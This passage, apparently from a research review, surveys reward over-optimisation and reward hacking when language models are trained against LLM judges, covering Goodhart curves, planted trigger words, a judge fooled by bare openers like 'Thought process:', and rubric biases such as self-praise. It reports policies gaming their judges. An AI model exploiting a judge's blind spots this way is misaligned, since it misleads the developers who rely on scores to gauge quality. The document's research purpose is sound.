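Quality rises at first because replacing B with A is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the score is to replace A with C, which lowers quality. Most of the increase in the score comes early, and the score rises by only 0.02 while quality falls.

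The argument that training can over-optimise against a judge depends on the judge sometimes scoring a worse response above a better one to the same prompt. Few people doubt that judges overrate some responses, but that alone does no harm. If a judge gave undeserved credit only to the best answer in each group, training would still move in the right direction.

The claim that training favours the highest scores is also too strong. GRPO compares a handful of samples and takes small steps, and most runs stop long before the policy finds the best-scoring response. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal even by the proxy. A weak optimiser can therefore delay the problem, perhaps until after the run has ended. But a policy can do harm before it reaches the maximum. In the example, quality is already below its starting level when C accounts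 for only half of the answers.

It is harder to settle in general whether the policy can reach the overrated responses. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never come across the behaviour in question. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tested this by searching for token strings that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best string they found was so improbable that a policy producing it just 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from its starting model, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. Training would be very unlikely to find it. But many overrated responses are common enough to appear in ordinary sampling. A response with a 2% chance per rollout appears in about 28% of groups of 16, and GRPO can reinforce it from the first step.

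The last premise holds for the training loop itself, because a frozen judge's scores are the loop's only information about quality. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. The people running the training, however, can stop early, replace the judge or add other reward terms, as Raj and colleagues did when their policy's reasoning shrank to nothing. The four premises therefore support the conclusion that, with enough training and no intervention, a policy will exploit any misranked response it can find. They do not establish how soon this will happen or how much quality will be lost.

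### Cases that test the definition

A judge that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, as the example with four rollouts showed. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward. This judge's gap is never zero, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the judge still ranks responses exactly as the true reward does. A constant gap, however large, is not over-optimisation.

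A judge with random noise is a less clear case. If its error changes each time it scores a response, the errors mostly cancel out over many groups. A frozen judge that always gives the same response the same score repeats its errors, even if they follow no pattern. The policy can then learn to produce the responses that the judge overrates. This is only the regressional shortfall while quality still rises, but it becomes over-optimisation when quality stops rising.

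A policy may also overfit its training prompts, for instance by memorising good answers. Gao and colleagues regard overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample. To distinguish overfitting from a fault in the judge, a developer can measure the judge's score and an independent score on the same new prompts. If both have fallen, the policy has failed to generalise and the judge has scored it correctly. If the judge's score has risen while the independent score has fallen, the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

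The hardest case is a loss of general ability. Training can damage skills that no training prompt exercises, as when Gnani.AI's policy began to copy text it should have translated. An independent score that included translation would fall while the judge's score on the training prompts rose, which would look just like over-optimisation on a graph. The judge might still have given the bad translations low scores if it had been used to score them. Having the judge score earlier and later answers to the same prompts would settle the question. If the earlier answers score higher, the problem is forgetting, and a better judge would not help unless the training prompts also changed.

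### The founding experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take many human judgments at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold judge, to label which of two responses was better in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each frozen proxy and tracked the gold score.

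The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and the team used PPO without a KL penalty. They also tried best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. The team measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves to the gold score:

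reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the gold score over the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how strongly the gains then decay. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted well and did not derive them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

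For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the reinforcement learning curve has slope 1 − log d. It peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e (about 2.72), which is a KL divergence of e², or about 7.4. The gain returns to zero when log d = 2, so d = e² and the KL divergence is e⁴, or about 55.

| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 25 | 55 | 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 2.00 | 2.61 | 2.72 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 0 | −1.78 |

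The curve is flat near the top. The gain is at least 90% of its maximum at any KL divergence between 4 and 16, so a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly but would struggle to notice having passed it. Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants are.

Larger proxy judges did better. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all of them and β fell smoothly with size. In the example, lowering β just from 1 to 0.8 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gain from 2.72 to 3.59. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not improve the gold score.

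A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about policies that are much larger.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so the two methods have different safe distances. The formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

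The gold judge is also a model and makes errors, as one of the published examples shows. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold judge gave it 0.48. Of 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold judge at −0.34. Of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was a pothole, which the gold judge scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the gold judge and what people actually want. A real policy could therefore start to get worse before its gold score falls.

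### Other shapes

Over-optimisation also appears without a separate judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods that learn directly from fixed pairs of responses. Summary quality, measured by GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a loose KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

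True reward does not always rise at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among a model's outputs without retraining it. With these methods, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an apparent case of decline from the start. The researchers trained a model on legal questions with GRPO and tested its accuracy on 84 questions that they had kept out of training:

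| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The drop is 14 questions, and accuracy might have risen briefly before step 15. But the final result leaves little doubt that accuracy fell, because the trained model scored 43 percentage points below the starting model on 320 questions. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon. The KL values are much smaller than those in the invented example, but GRPO software often reports KL as an average per token, so they may not be comparable with figures for whole responses.

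Quality can also collapse suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in games and simulations where the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward abruptly fell. A smooth curve fitted to the early part of such a run would not predict the drop.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Kwa and colleagues study how the size of a judge's worst errors affects over-optimisation. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original policy. If the policy instead produces errors above a million, it needs only one in every 100,000 responses for the same gain,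 and the KL divergence drops to about 0.0003. Nearly all of its responses are unchanged, so true quality barely changes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies like this, with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the errors are instead light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same 10-point gain requires a KL divergence of about 10, however large the errors are.

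The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. It also requires scores without an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward avoids the problem, and a judge that marks out of 10 or reports a share of rubric points is bounded. GRPO adds some protection because dividing by the standard deviation caps the advantage of any one rollout in a group of 16 at about 3.9, however much the judge overrates it. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, also appeared to have light-tailed scores, though one of the tests was ambiguous.

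The fall in the gold score is harder to explain if the judge's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a judge's errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved credit also tend to make responses worse. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

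One of their counterexamples shows how little dependence is needed. It involves a hypothetical judge that scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on middling ones. These errors average zero at every level of quality, so the judge has no consistent bias towards any kind of answer. Mild selection on its scores raises expected quality because excellent answers score well. As selection becomes extreme, expected quality returns to average because the very highest scores belong to middling answers with huge favourable errors.

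Laidlaw and colleagues study what a correlation at the start of training can guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the judge's score and true quality on the starting policy's responses. They prove that

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in units of their standard deviations at the start. The term χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved: for responses from the new policy, it is the average ratio of their new probability to their old one, minus 1. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favours responses that were once very rare.

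Suppose r is 0.8 and the score has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, quality must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so quality may have fallen. Even with a good initial correlation, a higher score therefore guarantees higher quality only while the policy stays close to where it started. Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The two were correlated at first, but training on the proxy with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2.

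### How far the judge's training data allows a policy to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the judge and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

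√(min(log M, K))

If response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m random responses is about σ√(2 log m) above average. A KL budget of K lets a policy behave roughly as though it could pick from e^K responses. But M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and a policy cannot reliably pick the best from a larger set than the data covers. The smaller of e^K and 2M therefore limits how much the policy can improve. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

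More data therefore brings diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles both log M (from 6.9 to 13.8) and the suggested KL budget, but raises the best gain by only about 41%. These figures ignore a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt generalise to another, which would lower both budgets.

The experiments used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results are not enough to determine which of the two logarithmic rules is right. With the larger proxies and error-free labels, the square root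 of log M predicted the results significantly better.

The theory gives a ceiling on quality that levels off as K grows, so it explains why quality stops rising but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule only by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, and left policy training for future work. The earlier finding that reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster than best-of-n suggests that their budgets won't apply unchanged to policy training. The rule is harder still to apply to a general-purpose model with a rubric, such as the gpt-4o-mini judge of Yang and colleagues, because its users don't know how many comparisons, if any, shaped its judgment of a given task.

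## Which errors of a judge a model can learn to exploit

The outcome of training depends mostly on whether the policy can cause the judge to make errors in the policy's favour. Developers rarely know what shaped a general-purpose judge, but they can measure its error rates on answers they know to be right or wrong. The judge with the lowest rates is not always the safest choice. In experiments, policies have learned well from a checker that rejected nearly every right answer, and have collapsed under one that made few mistakes at the start.

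### Random errors

Take a judge that simply passes or fails each answer. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that fail. Suppose that the errors are random, so the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Right answers then earn 1 − FNR on average and wrong answers earn FPR. The difference is

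J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that guesses at random, and negative for a judge that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a share q of the rollouts are right, that average is about FPR + qJ. Subtracting it leaves an expected (1 − q)J for a right answer and −qJ for a wrong one. With a perfect judge, these values would be 1 − q and −q. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. As long as J is positive, right answers still score higher than wrong ones on average.

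Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this kind of noise in GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai's team measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, which leaves half of the signal. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, so its J is about 0.90.

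The factor is exactly J only if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that the division multiplies this factor by the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to that of the judge's rewards. For the judge with a J of 0.50, this makes little difference when half of the answers are right, because the signal falls to 51% of its full strength instead of 50%. When only a tenth are right, it falls to 31%, so the policy loses the most signal on the problems it finds hard.

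Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what a weaker signal does over a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, however slowly. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while flipping some of the rewards at random, and its accuracy on new problems stopped rising and began to fall as J crossed zero, as predicted.

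In real training runs, random errors can lower the policy's final accuracy as well as slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this happens under a KL penalty. The errors weaken the reward's pull away from the starting policy, but the penalty's pull back towards it stays the same. Suppose a model starts out right 20% of the time, β is 0.2 and the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation. The model would end up right 97% of the time with a perfect judge, but only 75% if J were 0.5. With β at 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, both figures would be above 99.9%.

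More computation may not close the gap either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes adding random errors while training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. The loss of accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt.

The size of the loss also varies widely between policies. With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, El Mansouri and colleagues saw accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fall by 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 27 points for Qwen3-4B, although J was 0.3 for both. Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss came from the training setup, which lacked GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points.

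The judge with the higher J is not always the better one for training. El Mansouri and colleagues measured two reward models on school mathematics. AceMath-7B-RM passed 2.0% of wrong answers and failed 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59. The other, based on Llama 3.1, passed 21.6% and failed 32.4%, for a J of 0.46. Yet in all three comparisons without noise correction, the policy trained on AceMath's scores was 2 to 11 points less accurate. One possible reason is that the team made its wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones, and judges may score a policy's own mistakes differently. Another is that the reward models' errors were not random.

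### Errors that depend on the answer

Suppose a judge passes every right answer and every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, but fails all other wrong answers. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the phrase, the FPR is 1% and J is 0.99, so the judge looks nearly perfect. If the policy learns to use the phrase in every answer, the FPR rises to 100% and J falls to zero even though the judge has not changed, because J depends on the policy's current answers as well as on the judge.

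The phrase can spread quickly because it raises a rollout's advantage most on prompts where the policy is weakest. On a prompt that the policy cannot solve, one rollout in a group of 16 might contain the phrase and be the only one to pass. Its advantage would then be the maximum of about 3.9.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or on some property of the answer, such as a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

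Systematic false negatives do much less damage, because the policy gains by avoiding them. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues failed every answer that a language detector classed as English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, so J was close to zero. But one policy learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both then improved at the task. A policy can't avoid the false negatives if the judge fails every answer about some topic, because nothing it writes on that topic earns a reward.

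### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues compared different kinds of error using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly. They added one flaw at a time to the checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with four rollouts per question, and tested them on 500 new sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
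|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of right answers fail, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Right answers fail if they use a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any answer passes if it contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any answer passes if it contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

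Passing half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points. Passing every answer that contained the word "python" lowered it by 85 points, even though very few answers contained the word at first. The model trained with the "python" flaw lost more than reliability, because even with 16 attempts at each sum, it got only 4% of the sums right at least once, compared with 86% for the untrained model.

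The two trigger words differed in what the policies wrote along with them. With "Certainly", the policy opened its answer with the word and then did the arithmetic much as before. Soon nearly every rollout passed, so the policy had nothing more to learn from. With "python", the policy wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. It had no way to run code, so the result was nearly always wrong.

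J does not predict this collapse. The flawed checker never fails a right answer, so J cannot fall below zero, and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts aimless drift at worst. But their theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Here, an answer written as code always passed, whereas ordinary arithmetic passed only when it was right, about one time in five at the start. Because code passed more often, the policy stopped practising arithmetic.

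Another of their tests shows that removing errors can make a checker worse. The team narrowed the rule that passed answers close to the right one so that it accepted answers on only one side, either too high or too low. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate every time.

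The results held up across three random seeds and two other training algorithms. When the team trained a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo for 250 steps, it also reached a plateau with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python". But the task is narrow, and the flaws are cruder than most real ones.

### Why some triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how often a trigger appears in the policy's answers before training and by its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive when those answers are, on average, better than others to the same question, and negative when they are worse.

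The team tested this on OLMo with 51 three-word phrases, each of which served as the trigger in its own training run. All of them appeared in between 5% and 15% of the model's answers at the start. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
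| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases occur in ordinary explanations of a sum. The policy used them more and more, but it kept doing the arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy ended up copying those instructions repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and the policy never exploited it, presumably because rewards for right answers made the phrase rarer before the flaw could make it more common.

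A trigger also has to earn more reward, on average, than trying to solve the problem. When the "python" flaw worked only half of the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A likely reason is that code then passed about 50% of the time, and doing the arithmetic soon passed more often. Even before training, Qwen got 53% of the sums right with less random sampling. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, Qwen at first headed towards collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps.

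Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during its run, so the flaw that had ruined the other two models did not harm it. Testing a judge with one policy may therefore reveal little about which errors another policy will exploit.

### Exploitable errors in real judges

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploitable judge error discovered when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's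 solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept accepting it. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judge from the collapsed run passed them 67% of the time on average. On school mathematics, it accepted a lone colon 91% of the time. GPT-4o passed the empty responses 15% of the time, Claude 4 12% and o1 6%, though each passed at least one of the responses more than 35% of the time on at least one question set. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

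Ordinary tests did little to reveal the flaw. The judge that accepted a lone colon as a correct answer, despite having a reference answer to check against, was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a test of matching responses to reference answers. It also agreed closely with human graders. Test sets like VerifyBench contain real attempts at a problem, which rarely consist of only a colon.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports the same gap between testing and training for mathematics. Model-based judges were considerably more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers, but in training, policies found patterns that the judges wrongly marked as correct. The rule-based checkers' main fault was rejecting right answers in unfamiliar formats.

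Whether a policy finds such an error depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs by Li and others that used the same pass-or-fail judge on competition mathematics and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, within about 170 steps. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The exploitable error can also be in the software around the judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to people's. When the system replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the judge stopped giving ratings. The software then filled in a default of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average.

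But many false positives in real checkers do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tasks whose tests pass some faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20. The share of false positives stayed flat in two of the three model families and drifted down in the third, probably because a missing test helps only programs with a particular bug in a particular task. By contrast, "Thought process:" worked on almost any question, so every prompt gave the policy another chance to learn it.

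### CHERRL: one planted bias at a time

Most judges that score open-ended work have several biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to get around both problems. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on

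reward = rubric score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is 0.5 in the main runs. If rubric scores run from 0 to 1, an answer that earns 0.6 and has the feature gets 1.1, more than a perfect answer without it. The team records the rubric score separately and treats it as the true quality. It is "clean" only in the sense that nobody added a bias to it, since the rubric judge may have biases of its own.

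Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B as the policy with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They planted four biases. The lexical bias favoured certain words, the tone bias phrases of blessing, the self-praise bias answers that praised themselves, and the format bias a fixed structure. They tried each bias on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, which made eight runs.

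They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two things were true. The average reward had to exceed the average rubric score by a set amount, and the feature had to appear in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. To keep the date from depending on one arbitrary choice, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. Six of the eight runs showed hacking:

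| Prompts | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In these runs, the reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The policy did not exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in their settings for the policy to find them in time. They did not test this explanation, though it would fit the results with planted trigger words.

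### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues use the term discoverability for how soon a policy finds a bias, and they link it to how often the favoured feature accompanies good answers. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. It is the odds that a good answer (one with a rubric score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that any other answer has it. For example, if the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 33% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups.

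The policy tended to find biases with higher odds ratios sooner. The proposed explanation is that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training on quality makes it more common, or at least does not suppress it, so the policy has more chances to receive the bonus. The odds of self-praise appearing in a good answer were about half the odds of it appearing in another one, so the quality reward discouraged self-praise while the bonus encouraged it.

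Six runs are a small sample. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The order is exactly as predicted within each set of prompts, which strengthens the evidence. But both low ratios are for self-praise, so something else about that bias could explain the late onsets. The comparison excludes the two runs without hacking.

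Raising α increased the bonus and, as expected, brought the onset forward. When Wang and colleagues repeated runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0, biases with lower odds ratios still took longer to find.

### How fast a policy exploits it

The team's second concept, exploitability, is how fast the behaviour spreads after the policy finds it. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which spread slowly.

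Wang and colleagues attribute this to how hard the pattern is to write. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded every time with the favoured words, 99% of the time with the tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. A bigger bonus did not help, as the policy took about 140 steps to go from using the format in 20% of its high-scoring answers to 30%, whatever the value of α. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one slow run, and a larger model might find the format easy.

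A bias that takes longer to find is not necessarily less harmful. The table below gives the models' scores after training, on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench itself for the others.

| Model | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained with no planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
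| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise was the feature least associated with good answers. The policies found it last, but it did the most damage on both tests. The trigger words showed the same pattern. Rewarding a habit of good answers led to a plateau, while rewarding a common habit of bad ones led to collapse. When a judge favours a feature weakly linked to quality, the policy can therefore take longer to find the bias, which can then do more harm. A trial run that ends before step 460 could miss the most harmful bias in the set.

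## Whether judges reward correct reasoning or convincing reasoning

A developer who suspects that a judge favours self-praise can search the policy's answers for it. A bias towards arguments that look sound is harder to notice, because it rewards the policy for making its mistakes more convincing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about reinforcement learning from AI feedback, warns that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

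### Scoring the answer or the steps

An outcome reward is one score for a whole rollout, usually for reaching the right final answer. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. Suppose a policy works out 3 × (4 + 5) by writing "4 + 5 = 8" and then "3 × 8 = 27". Both steps are wrong but the answer is right, so the rollout gets the full outcome reward, while an accurate process reward would be low for both steps.

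Process rewards usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a judge trained to score individual steps. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) report in *VeriGate* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 46% of their competition problems, so an answer checker gave GRPO no training signal on those problems. A PRM can still provide one by giving higher scores to the failed attempts that came closer. However, standard GRPO needs one number per rollout, so developers have to combine the step scores, for instance by multiplying them or taking the lowest.

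### How a visible argument affects a judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked ten judges to mark answers as right or wrong, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% of 500 factual questions right. The error rates below are calculated from the results for three of the judges.

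| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weakest of the three judges accepted nearly every answer once it could read the reasoning. The other two caught more errors when they could read it, but also rejected more right answers. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, mainly because most of the answers were wrong. But its J, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.62 to 0.48. DeepSeek's J rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.52.

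When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its better-written reasoning made every judge, even the strong ones, more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into otherwise fluent reasoning. This made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and false facts had a larger effect. The judges therefore responded to accuracy as well as fluency, but a policy can improve its score through fluency alone.

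Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern for a checker with no answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. As a policy improves during training, a frozen judge may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on verdicts of this kind. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K, then judged its own answers by reading the reasoning, without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used DPO to make the model favour the accepted kind. After two rounds with fresh questions, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 test questions with the correct answers, called the hidden anchor because neither the model being trained nor the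 judge saw them.

The share of answers the judge approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers it accepted by the end were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

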